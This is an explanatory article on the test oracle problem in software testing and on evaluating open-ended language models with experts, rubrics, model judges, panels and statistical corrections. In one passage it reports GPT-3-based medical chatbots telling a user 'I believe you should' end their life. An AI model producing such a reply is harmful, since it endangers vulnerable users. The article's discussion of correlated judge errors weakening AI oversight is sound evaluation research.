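# The test oracle problem and the evaluation of open-ended AI models

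## What is a test oracle, and why do open-ended AI models lack one?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether the results are acceptable. The test oracle is the procedure or person that does the checking. A short list of known answers is enough to check a function that identifies leap years: 2024 and 2000 are leap years, and 1900 is not. Someone testing a program that simulates a new aircraft wing may have no such list and no affordable way to make one. Software researchers call this difficulty the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues that much later work builds on, traces the phrase "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden.

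The test oracle problem is severe for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These open-ended models accept any typed request, whether for a proof of a theorem or for personal advice. Most requests have many acceptable answers, and nobody has fully specified what makes an answer acceptable. Companies still test these models and publish the scores. The conclusions a score can support depend on which requests the testers tried and what they used as an oracle.

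### Choosing inputs and judging outputs

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output it produces, and the oracle. The program already exists and running it produces the output, so the tester only has to choose the input and judge the output.

Most testing theory is about choosing inputs. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, reviewed the foundational papers of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s and found that they focused on test selection: which inputs to pick, when a set of inputs is large enough, and how to compare two sets. One author they quote reduced the whole subject to "find a graph and cover it". The papers assumed that every tester would have an oracle. John Gourlay's influential formal framework gave each testing system exactly one oracle and required only that it pass correct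 programs, so even an oracle that passed every program would qualify. Patel and Hierons (2018), in *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems*, likewise say that software testing rests on the assumption that an oracle is always available.

The neglect matters because the oracle can determine which set of tests is better. Staats and colleagues show this with a program of a few lines that reads a number at each step and should output the number it read one step earlier (0 at the first step). Because of a fault, it doubles every number it stores. There are 100 possible inputs, from −49 to 50. One tester runs all 100 one-step tests, and another runs a single two-step test picked at random. If the oracle checks only the output, the one-step tests never find the fault, because the first output is always 0. The two-step test finds it with probability 0.99, missing it only when the first number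 is 0. If the oracle also checks the stored number, the one-step tests do better, finding the fault with certainty, while the two-step test finds it with probability 0.9999.

A more recent paper, *Nexus* (2025), roughly measures the imbalance between choosing inputs and predicting outputs. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote unit tests (short automatic checks of a piece of code) from the plain-language descriptions in seven benchmarks, and researchers traced every faulty test to its cause by hand. Bad inputs accounted for at most about 20 percent of the faulty tests on any benchmark. In the rest, the model had chosen a valid input but predicted the wrong output. The exact shares mean little, because the model is small and now old, and an input is hard to get wrong when nearly any value will do. Still, the direction is plausible, because thinking of a case to try is usually easier than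 working out what should happen in it.

### Weyuker's non-testable programs

Elaine Weyuker, a computer scientist then at New York University, challenged the assumption in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if determining the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. A program of the second kind can therefore become testable when checking its output gets easier. Patel and Hierons note that researchers now use "non-testable system" and "oracle problem" interchangeably.

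Weyuker distinguished three classes of such programs. Some are written to find an answer that nobody knows. Some produce too much output for anyone to check all of it. In the third class, the tester has misunderstood the specification and, without realizing it, compares the output with the solution to a different problem. Unlike in the first two classes, the tester here has an oracle, but it is the wrong one.

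Weyuker also saw that testers without an oracle usually have a partial oracle, meaning they can recognise some wrong outputs without knowing the right one. Someone checking a balance sheet may not know a large company's total assets to the dollar, but can tell that $300 is wrong. In her other example, a tester who remembers that the sine rises from 0.5 at 30 degrees to about 0.707 at 45 can reject 0.8 as the sine of 42 degrees without knowing that the correct value is about 0.669. This check would not catch an answer of 0.65, because it lies within the expected range.

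### What an oracle can get wrong

About three decades later, Barr and colleagues formalized the vocabulary. They start from test activities, which are stimuli and responses. A stimulus is anything the tester does to the system, and a response is anything the tester can observe afterwards, including running time or power use. A test oracle D is a partial function from sequences of these activities to true (accept) or false (reject). "Partial" means that D may have no verdict for some sequences. For a program that squares its input, D would return true whenever the output o equals i², where i is the input.

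Next to D they set the ground truth G, an ideal oracle that gives the right verdict on every sequence. Outside trivial cases nobody has access to G. Its purpose is to define two virtues of a real oracle:

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a): whatever the oracle accepts is right.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a): the oracle accepts whatever is right.

It is easy to make an oracle either sound or complete, since one that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Barr and colleagues hold that an oracle cannot in general be both. Staats and colleagues, who use the same definitions, give an everyday example of an incomplete oracle. The expected value is 1⅓, the program prints 1.3334, and the oracle rejects the result even though it is accurate enough for the purpose. They consider soundness rarer than completeness in practice, because an oracle usually checks only some of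 what a program does and misses faults that show up elsewhere.

The $300 balance sheet shows why the definition needs the word "partial". If the tester treats every figure that passes the check as correct, the check is complete but badly unsound, since $2 million passes whether or not it is the true total. If the tester draws no conclusion from a pass, the same check never accepts a wrong figure, because it never accepts any figure. A good deal of trouble with test results comes from reporting "no fault found" as "correct".

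Some papers swap the terms "soundness" and "completeness". Simao and Petrenko (2014), in *Generating Complete and Finite Test Suite for ioco*, call a test suite sound if every system that conforms to the specification passes it, which Barr and colleagues call completeness. In *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023), soundness means that every reported bug is real, which is also completeness in Barr and colleagues' terms. The swap makes sense because a tool is called sound when its positive results are correct, and a positive result is a bug report for a bug finder but an acceptance for an oracle.

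Barr and colleagues define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1, for judges that are right only most of the time. It is probabilistically sound if every output it accepts with a probability clearly above one half is correct, and probabilistically complete if it accepts every correct output with such a probability. This margin above one half lets the tester ask repeatedly and use the majority verdict. If a judge has a 60 percent chance of a correct verdict on some output, the majority of 101 independent votes is correct about 98 percent of the time. But the margin has to hold for each output separately, so repeated votes won't correct a judge that consistently accepts one kind of mistake.

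Barr and colleagues also sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the source of the oracle. Specified oracles (317 publications) compare behaviour with a formal specification. Derived oracles (245) use some other source, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program, an independently written second program (a pseudo-oracle), or a relation that must hold between outputs for related inputs (a metamorphic relation). Implicit oracles (76) detect faults such as crashes, which are wrong in nearly any program, so they require no knowledge of what the program is for. The remaining 56 publications (8 percent) cover the case where no automatic oracle is available and a human has to judge, and most of them look for ways to reduce that person's effort.

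Open-ended models fall largely into that 8 percent, but language models have also become a possible new kind of oracle. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 newer studies in which a language model writes the oracle for a program or acts as the oracle itself. Six of their seven categories correspond to categories in the older scheme. In the seventh, the verdict rests only on what the model learned in training. Just over half of the studies reach a verdict without any specification.

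### Sampled answers

A conventional program usually gives the same output when it receives the same input twice, but a language model often does not. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems* (Aleti, 2023) describes the simplest policy, which is to take the most probable token. More commonly, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is finished. Each draw affects everything after it, so two answers that first differ at the fifth word may end up recommending different things.

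A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw a token other than the most probable one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, they become about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the chance of drawing the most probable token approaches 1. Another setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens before the draw. With p = 0.9, the software keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

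Even at temperature 0, a model can give inconsistent outputs when the same query is repeated, and subtle changes in wording can invert its answer. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues cite earlier findings of both problems in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, and argue that testers should think of correctness as a distribution of outcomes. If a model fails a given request one time in ten, a tester who tries it only once has a 90% chance of recording a pass. None of the six open-source testing tools they examined had an explicit mechanism for judging several runs of the same input together.

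A program with random output can still have a test oracle. If a program returns a random route through a maze, a tester can follow the route and see whether it leads out.

### Four ways to lose an oracle

Whether a test oracle exists depends on the task. A task can lack one for four reasons, and each has a different remedy.

An open-ended model may have no written specification, by which Mughal and Bilal mean an explicit description of the intended behaviour that others can inspect. This is common in ordinary software too; Barr and colleagues remark that specifications, when they exist at all, quickly fall out of date. Dobslaw and colleagues say that developers who build on language models often start with only a vague understanding of what to test. Someone can write the requirements for a narrow product, but requirements for a model that accepts any request would have to cover everything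 people might ask.

A task may also have many acceptable answers. The most familiar kind of oracle, comparison with an expected output, then doesn't work, even when everyone agrees on what is acceptable. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a set of 177 software repairs that assessors had judged correct. Of these, 45 differed textually from the developers' repair, and some changed a different place in the code. The remedy is to check whether an answer has the property that matters, as with the route through the maze, rather than whether it resembles a reference.

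Some answers are too long, or require too much expertise, for anyone to check at a reasonable cost. Weyuker described the same problem in programs that produce too much output to check, and Barr and colleagues discuss it as the human oracle cost. Aleti adds that generative systems need a very large number of test cases, so labelling each one by hand can be infeasible. A patient specialist could still act as the oracle for these answers, and more money or better tools will make that practical.

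Finally, reasonable people may disagree about what is correct. Aleti observes that correctness in a creative task can vary with personal preference and cultural context. Engineers have a milder version of this problem. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) concedes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, then assumes agreement and suggests leaving the verdict to the author of the code change. That works well enough when one person is responsible for the decision. Barr and colleagues allow for a philosophical view that correctness simply is a human assessment, so a human oracle can be both sound and complete. But on that view, two people who disagree create two ground truths, and an oracle that is sound relative to one may be unsound relative to the other. More expertise may not settle the disagreement, so somebody has to decide whose judgement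 counts.

### A proof, a bug fix and a family dispute

Suppose a user asks a model to prove a theorem in a formal language such as Lean. A proof checker can then verify mechanically that each step follows from the rules of the logic, even though the theorem may have hundreds of proofs and this one may run to thousands of lines that no human will ever read. The checker accepts only valid proofs and, within limits of time and memory, accepts any valid proof in its language, so it is sound and complete for the formal statement. A person still has to check that the statement expresses the theorem the user had in mind.

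Bug fixes come next on the scale. In SWE-bench, a widely used family of benchmarks, the model receives a description of a problem and a copy of a real project's code. It writes a patch, and unit tests determine whether the patch is accepted. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes these tests as necessary but insufficient, because a correct patch must pass them but an incorrect one may pass too. In Barr and colleagues' terms, that would make them a complete but unsound oracle. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an analysis of 251 patches from one system, of which 12.75 percent were wrong but still passed, and a study of three systems in which, on average, 7.8 percent of the patches that passed were wrong.

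Correct patches do not always pass the tests either. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports an audit of 27.6 percent of the tasks in one version of the benchmark, a subset that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions. The audit focused on tasks likely to have problems, so the share across that whole version may be much smaller, but it is at least about 16 percent.

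OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require implementation details that the task description doesn't mention, so working patches fail, which is close to the case of Weyuker's tester with the wrong specification in mind. Other tests check too little, so incomplete patches pass. Human engineers judged this second fault to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of the tasks, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found 4.1 percent. The pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the intact tasks and no others would score about 70 percent, so some of the passes must have come from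 broken tasks.

Wu and colleagues describe a stranger case from an earlier generation of repair tools. The tools were repairing the PHP interpreter, and the test setup let the patched interpreter help judge its own tests. Even so, unit tests are a good oracle compared with what is available for most things people ask of a model. They are fast and repeatable, and auditors can find mistakes in them by checking them against what the software is meant to do.

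Now suppose the user writes that their brother borrowed money from their mother, will not pay it back, and expects an invitation to the wedding, and asks what to do. No specification defines the correct reply. Several different replies would be decent, and some of them contradict each other. It may take months to find out whether the advice was good, and that depends on facts about the family that the tester will never learn. Two experienced counsellors could disagree about the same reply.

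The tester does have a partial oracle, which can rule out some bad replies. Aleti mentions medical chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-3 that could answer the question "Should I end my life?" with "I believe you should". A tester can reject that reply without a reference answer. The tester can also reject a reply to the wedding question that invents a law or mixes up who owes whom, but has only opinions about which of the remaining replies are good.

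| | Formal proof | Bug fix with unit tests | Advice on a family dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | The formal statement | A problem description, often incomplete | None |
| Many acceptable answers | Yes, and harmless | Yes, and some tests reject them | Yes, some in conflict |
| Too long or expert to check | For people, yes; for the checker, no | Tests are quick, careful review is slow | Results may take months to appear |
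| Reasonable people disagree | No, once they agree on the statement | Sometimes | Often |
| Available oracle | Sound and complete | Errs in both directions | Partial |

One model may receive all three requests within an hour, so calling it testable or untestable as a whole makes little sense. Even a single reply may be only partly checkable. If the advice about the brother mentions a deadline for recovering a debt, a lawyer can check the deadline, but that does not settle whether the rest of the advice is good. A high score on proofs is solid evidence of how well the model handles proofs, but the proof checker cannot be used to test whether that performance carries over to advice.

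Judging outputs and choosing inputs are separate problems. The proof checker checks proofs almost perfectly, but it doesn't help the tester decide which theorems to try. A model that proves a thousand theorems may fail on the next because, as Weyuker pointed out, infinitely many programs give the right results on any finite set of tests and a wrong one somewhere else. For family advice, the tester could collect every letter ever sent to a newspaper's advice column and still have no agreed way to mark the model's replies.

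## What can stand in for a missing oracle?

A tester without an oracle can still get verdicts from a second program, a human expert, a written rubric, a language model acting as judge, or a panel of such judges. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending a verdict. They call this the verdict's source of authority and distinguish it from the mechanism that computes pass or fail. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" describes only a mechanism. If a model judge rejects a reply for contradicting a written policy, the tester can defend the verdict by citing that policy. Without such a document, the tester can point only to whatever the judge learned in training.

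### A second program

In 1981 Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker described the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently to do the same job as the one being tested. The tester runs both programs on the same input and compares the outputs. If they differ, at least one program is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. If they agree, the tester takes the output to be correct, which assumes that the two programmers did not make the same mistake.

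This approach scales well because nobody has to work out the right answers by hand. Engineers also use it in running systems, where they call it N-version programming. Several versions of a program receive the same input, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) lists some two-program systems that were already in service. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected if the two outputs differed by more than a set amount, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if the outputs disagreed.

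The cost of writing extra versions was long a major obstacle. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made them cheap, and that people have started experimenting with them again. Some of the systems that Mughal and Bilal reviewed have one model write several implementations and treat their consensus as the expected answer. Mughal and Bilal consider this the weakest form of independence, weaker than comparing existing programs and much weaker than using a reference that someone developed separately.

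A pseudo-oracle can also raise false alarms. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, correct programs seemed to fail because they did their arithmetic in a different order and rounded differently. The problem is much worse with language models, because two good replies to the user whose brother won't repay their mother will almost never match word for word. Direct comparison therefore works only for short answers, such as a number or a label.

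### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Researchers in two earlier experiments had assumed that they do. Those researchers counted an output as correct whenever the programs agreed, and so could have missed a mistake that the programs shared.

Students at the two universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a program only after it had passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests.

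The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 inputs with shared failures. The actual number was about ten times that, far too many to attribute to chance.

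Some pairs did much worse than that. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 on which version 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. A tester who used version 20 as the pseudo-oracle for version 8 might have found nothing wrong with version 8. However, Knight and Leveson counted failures on the same input whether or not the wrong outputs matched, so comparing the two programs could still have exposed some of them.

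The data also show why the method is useful. The 27 programs failed 18,962 times, and about 80 percent of those failures occurred on inputs where no other version failed. Comparing versions would have exposed all of those failures, though a tester can't learn from the comparison how many others remain.

Roughly half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if they form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. But programs with the same fault do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is risky with limited precision, but this caused two or more of them to fail together on only eight inputs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different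 people to make the same mistakes. The program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to other applications. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. The experiment shows that separate authorship alone does not justify multiplying two programs' failure rates to estimate how often both fail together, though it does not show that all independently written programs share failures at this rate.

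### Experts and rubrics

Testers usually measure the other substitutes against a human expert. In *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, a survey of ways to grade generated text, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) treat human evaluation as the gold standard and say it is always needed. Experts draw on training and experience, and testers can ask them for their reasons. But experts are slow and expensive, and people have biases too. Model judges tend to favour wordy answers and answers in certain positions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have sometimes found the same biases in human annotators.

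Experts also disagree, and a raw agreement rate can hide how much. Suppose two experts each pass 90 percent of replies but choose which ones at random. They will still agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If a is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e).

If the two experts agree on 91 percent of replies, kappa is only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

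People disagree even about very short questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item. In two of them, people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On some items all 100 people chose the same label, while on others they split almost evenly among the three. These annotators were not specialists, and specialists might agree more. But a paragraph of family advice leaves much more room for disagreement than a choice among three labels.

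Model judges agree with experts in some comparisons but not in others. Gao and colleagues describe an early study in which ChatGPT and a related model rated stories from 1 to 5, and their ratings were consistent with those of experts. But ratings can be similar overall even if the raters disagree about many individual stories. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the human engineers blamed overly lax tests more than twice as often as the supervised AI agents did. If the engineers were right, the agents missed more than half of these cases.

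A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good answer. For the loan to the brother, it might require that a reply get right who owes whom, avoid inventing laws, and consider what the mother wants. Experts can then argue about the list once instead of about every reply. Mughal and Bilal hold that a rubric written for a single test run has the authority of the person who supplied it, while a lasting rubric that others can inspect counts as a specification, whoever wrote it.

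A rubric can accept bad replies or reject good ones. This rubric is unsound because a reply can meet all three criteria and still be cruel. If it also required every reply to recommend a written repayment plan, it would be incomplete, because it would reject some good advice. Someone also has to judge whether a particular reply really considers what the mother wants, and testers increasingly use a language model to do this.

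### Model judges

A tester can ask a model judge for a score, a choice between two answers, a ranking, a yes or no, or a list of errors. The instructions resemble those for human graders, and the judge can read thousands of answers in the time an expert needs for a few. Judges vary widely in quality. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a benchmark on which their accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80 percent.

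Random marking mistakes are fairly harmless when comparing two models because they tend to average out, but Goel and colleagues found a kind that does not. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions in two forms. The first was multiple choice, marked with an answer key. In the second, the models answered in their own words, and nine judge models marked the answers right or wrong without seeing the key. Goel and colleagues also measured how similar each judge was to each model, meaning how much more often the two would choose the same option than expected from their accuracies alone.

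Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice form of the questions, the Llama model did better, with 51 percent against 41. Similar models might deserve higher scores if they are also more accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Similarity and score were still correlated, at between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge, so keeping a model from judging its own answers doesn't remove the bias. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores.

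*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows the likely mechanism in an experiment that used each judge's own answers as the answer key. A tested model gained credit when it gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and lost credit when it was right and the judge was wrong. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. This setup is harsher than ordinary judging, because a judge may recognise a good answer that it could not have produced. The result is still worrying for anyone testing the strongest model available, since there is no stronger model to judge it.

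### Do different models make different mistakes?

A judge model from another company can still share the tested model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues looked at the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

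Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what this costs. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of false claims that two judges accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

The first term is the rate at which both judges would err if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose each judge accepts 10 percent of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2 percent. The joint error rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two individual error rates, and versions 8 and 20 of the radar program reached that limit.

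The 0.36 comes from their tests of 15 open-weight models, from five families, on true and false claims. They used a simple trained classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families. Yet pairing models from different families barely helped. With this kind of classifier, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another kind it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

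The formula makes this less surprising. If two judges each have an error rate of 10 percent, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of cases both get wrong from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving one judge's error rate reduces it to 2.9 percent. Other things equal, a tester should probably prefer a more accurate judge to one from a different company.

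Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both do this share an error. When the models gave their verdicts as text, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could certify at least 11 percent without labels. The rest were consistent mistakes, in which both models accepted the false claim and at least one rejected the true one. Some of the models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026. With any models, though, the check cannot distinguish two judges that make the same consistent mistake from two that are right.

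### Repeated runs and panels

Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish atomic oracles from aggregated ones. An atomic oracle gives a verdict on a single output. It may be deterministic, like a program that checks whether the output is valid JSON (a common data format), or variable, like a model judge that passes an answer once and fails it the next time. An aggregated oracle applies an atomic oracle several times and combines the verdicts.

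A tester can repeat an evaluation in several ways. Running the tested model again on the same request shows how often it fails that request. Running the judge again on the same output only averages out the judge's randomness. The tester can also change the wording of the request or the model's settings, or give the same output to different judges. Anyone who reports "8 out of 10 passed" should say which of these they did.

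The tester also needs a rule for combining the verdicts. In an example from Dobslaw and colleagues, a response that must be in JSON passes only if every run follows the format, while a response that should be polite passes if most runs are polite. The tester can instead report the whole distribution of results rather than a single pass or fail. The tester may also give more weight to more reliable judges or more serious cases.

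A rule that fails a model for a single bad output works badly when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 1 percent of good outputs, independently each time. Over 20 runs, a flawless model would then fail the test about 18 percent of the time. For requirements where a single violation is unacceptable, the tester needs a deterministic check or a person to review each violation the judge reports.

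A panel of judges is an aggregated oracle too. Five of the six testing tools that Dobslaw and colleagues examined can combine several judging signals. The hope is that judges with different weaknesses will outvote each other's mistakes, but this again depends on independence. Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 of the sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, counting a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes among k judges:

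k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The nine judges were therefore equivalent to about two independent judges. Adding more would hardly help, because the equivalent number approaches a limit of 1/φ, or about 2.6, as the panel grows. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the items and its best member on 71.8 percent, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap, even when they could use the correct labels.

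Even when all nine judges gave the same label, which happened on 319 items, the human majority disagreed with them about 9 percent of the time. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided. But differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap, and the effective panel size was also two on a task that asked judges which of two responses was better. Human annotators share errors too, but less often, and their corresponding effective panel sizes ranged from 4.0 to 5.8.

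Asking one model many times is no safer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 for each case. Models often repeated the same wrong answer, and in a smaller check, models from different companies shared such confident errors more often than chance would explain.

### Correcting a failure rate for judge error

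Suppose a tester wants to know the failure rate p, the share of a model's outputs that are bad, and has only an imperfect judge. The judge catches a share s of the bad outputs and passes a share c of the good ones. It then flags two groups: the bad outputs it catches, which make up ps of the total, and the good outputs it wrongly rejects, which make up (1 − p)(1 − c). The share it flags is therefore

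q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges and observe that most published evaluations report only the judge's raw score.

When failures are rare, the raw score can be far too high even with an excellent judge. Suppose p is 0.1 percent, s is 95 percent and c is 99 percent. Of 100,000 outputs, 100 are bad, and the judge catches 95 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 99,900 good outputs, which is 999. The raw score is therefore 1,094 out of 100,000, or about 1.09 percent, almost eleven times the true failure rate. Only about 9 percent of the flagged outputs are bad.

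The error can go in either direction. With the same judge, the raw score is too high when the true failure rate is below about 17 percent and too low when it is above that. This makes models look more alike than they are. If s + c − 1 is 0.4, a real difference of ten percentage points between two models appears as four. If s + c = 1, the judge flags good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdicts provide no information about p, however many are collected.

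The correction works only if the tester knows s and c, and when failures are rare, the tester must know them very precisely. In the example, c is 99.0 percent. A tester who believes it is 99.1 percent gets a corrected failure rate of 0.21 percent, twice the true rate, while one who believes it is 98.9 percent gets a rate slightly below zero.

The tester must also measure s and c against something more trustworthy than the judge. If the tester uses a second model judge, the formula recovers the share of outputs that the second judge would flag, whether or not they are bad, and an output that both judges wrongly accept counts as a success for both. Similarly, calibrating against experts recovers the share of outputs that those experts would reject. Lee and colleagues assume that the experts agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. That is a modest assumption for a proof or a drug dose,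 but for advice about the brother, someone first has to choose whose judgement counts, and the corrected number depends on that choice.

### How many expert labels are enough?

To estimate s and c, experts label a sample of outputs that the judge has also marked. The uncertainty of the corrected rate comes from three places: the n outputs that only the judge has marked, the m₁ outputs that experts labelled bad, and the m₂ outputs that experts labelled good. In the notation used above, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive is approximately

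[q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/m₂] / (s + c − 1)².

Judge verdicts are easy to collect, so the tester can make n very large and the first term nearly disappears. The rest depends on the expert labels. A weak judge makes all the terms larger because its s + c − 1 is small and appears squared in the denominator.

A small sample is enough when failures are common and the judge is accurate. Suppose 20 percent of outputs are bad and s and c are both 95 percent. If experts label 200 outputs chosen at random, about 40 will be bad, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate will be about ±3.4 percentage points. Without the judge, the same 200 labels would give about ±5.5 points, and experts would have to label more than 500 outputs to reach ±3.4.

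A worse model judge replaces fewer true labels. Kohli cites a proof that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. Because the most capable models have no more capable judge, a model judge can at best halve the experts' work in evaluating them.

When failures are rare, correcting for the judge's errors gives a less precise estimate than not using the judge at all. With the judge from the earlier example, experts would have to label about 43,000 good outputs to estimate a failure rate of 0.1 percent to within 0.1 percentage points. If they ignored the judge and labelled 43,000 random outputs, they would find around 43 failures and know the rate to within about 0.03 points.

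The judge is more useful as a filter here. Experts could review only the 1,094 outputs it flagged out of 100,000 and would confirm about 95 failures, which gives a lower bound on the number of bad outputs without any assumption about c. To estimate how many the judge missed, the tester still needs s, which can't be estimated from the confirmed failures because the judge caught all of them. Experts would have to find bad outputs in some other way, such as by searching a random sample of those the judge passed. Planting failures would take less work, but planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones.

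Labels for one model may not carry over to another. Lee and colleagues show that a tester can reuse s and c on a different mix of good and bad outputs if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. Fiedler checked this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. In mathematics, Gemma 4 31B, a larger model from the same family as Gemma 3, judged both about equally well, with s + c − 1 at 0.64 for the Gemma answers and 0.67 for the Qwen answers. In biology, it was 0.18 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. The judge's bias towards its own family can't fully explain this gap, because a judge from Mistral showed a similar one, with 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

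In one of these subjects, using the same s and c for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the worse model was better. Fiedler therefore recommends labelling some answers from each model before comparing them, and treating every estimate with caution when s + c − 1 is low. When it is 0.09, the formula multiplies any error in its numerator by about eleven.

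## Can relations between outputs replace known right answers?

In metamorphic testing, the tester runs one system on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. This requires neither the expert labels needed to calibrate a model judge nor the second program that someone must write for a pseudo-oracle.

*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a program that computes sines. For an input of 12 radians it prints −0.5365, and a tester without a table of sines can't tell whether that is right. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the tester can also run the program on π − 12, which is about −8.858. If the two outputs differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without knowing either correct value.

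Here 12 is the source input, subtracting it from π is the transformation, and −8.858 is the follow-up input. The metamorphic relation is the rule that the two outputs must be equal. Once someone has written the rule down, a computer can pick random values of x and check as many pairs as time allows.

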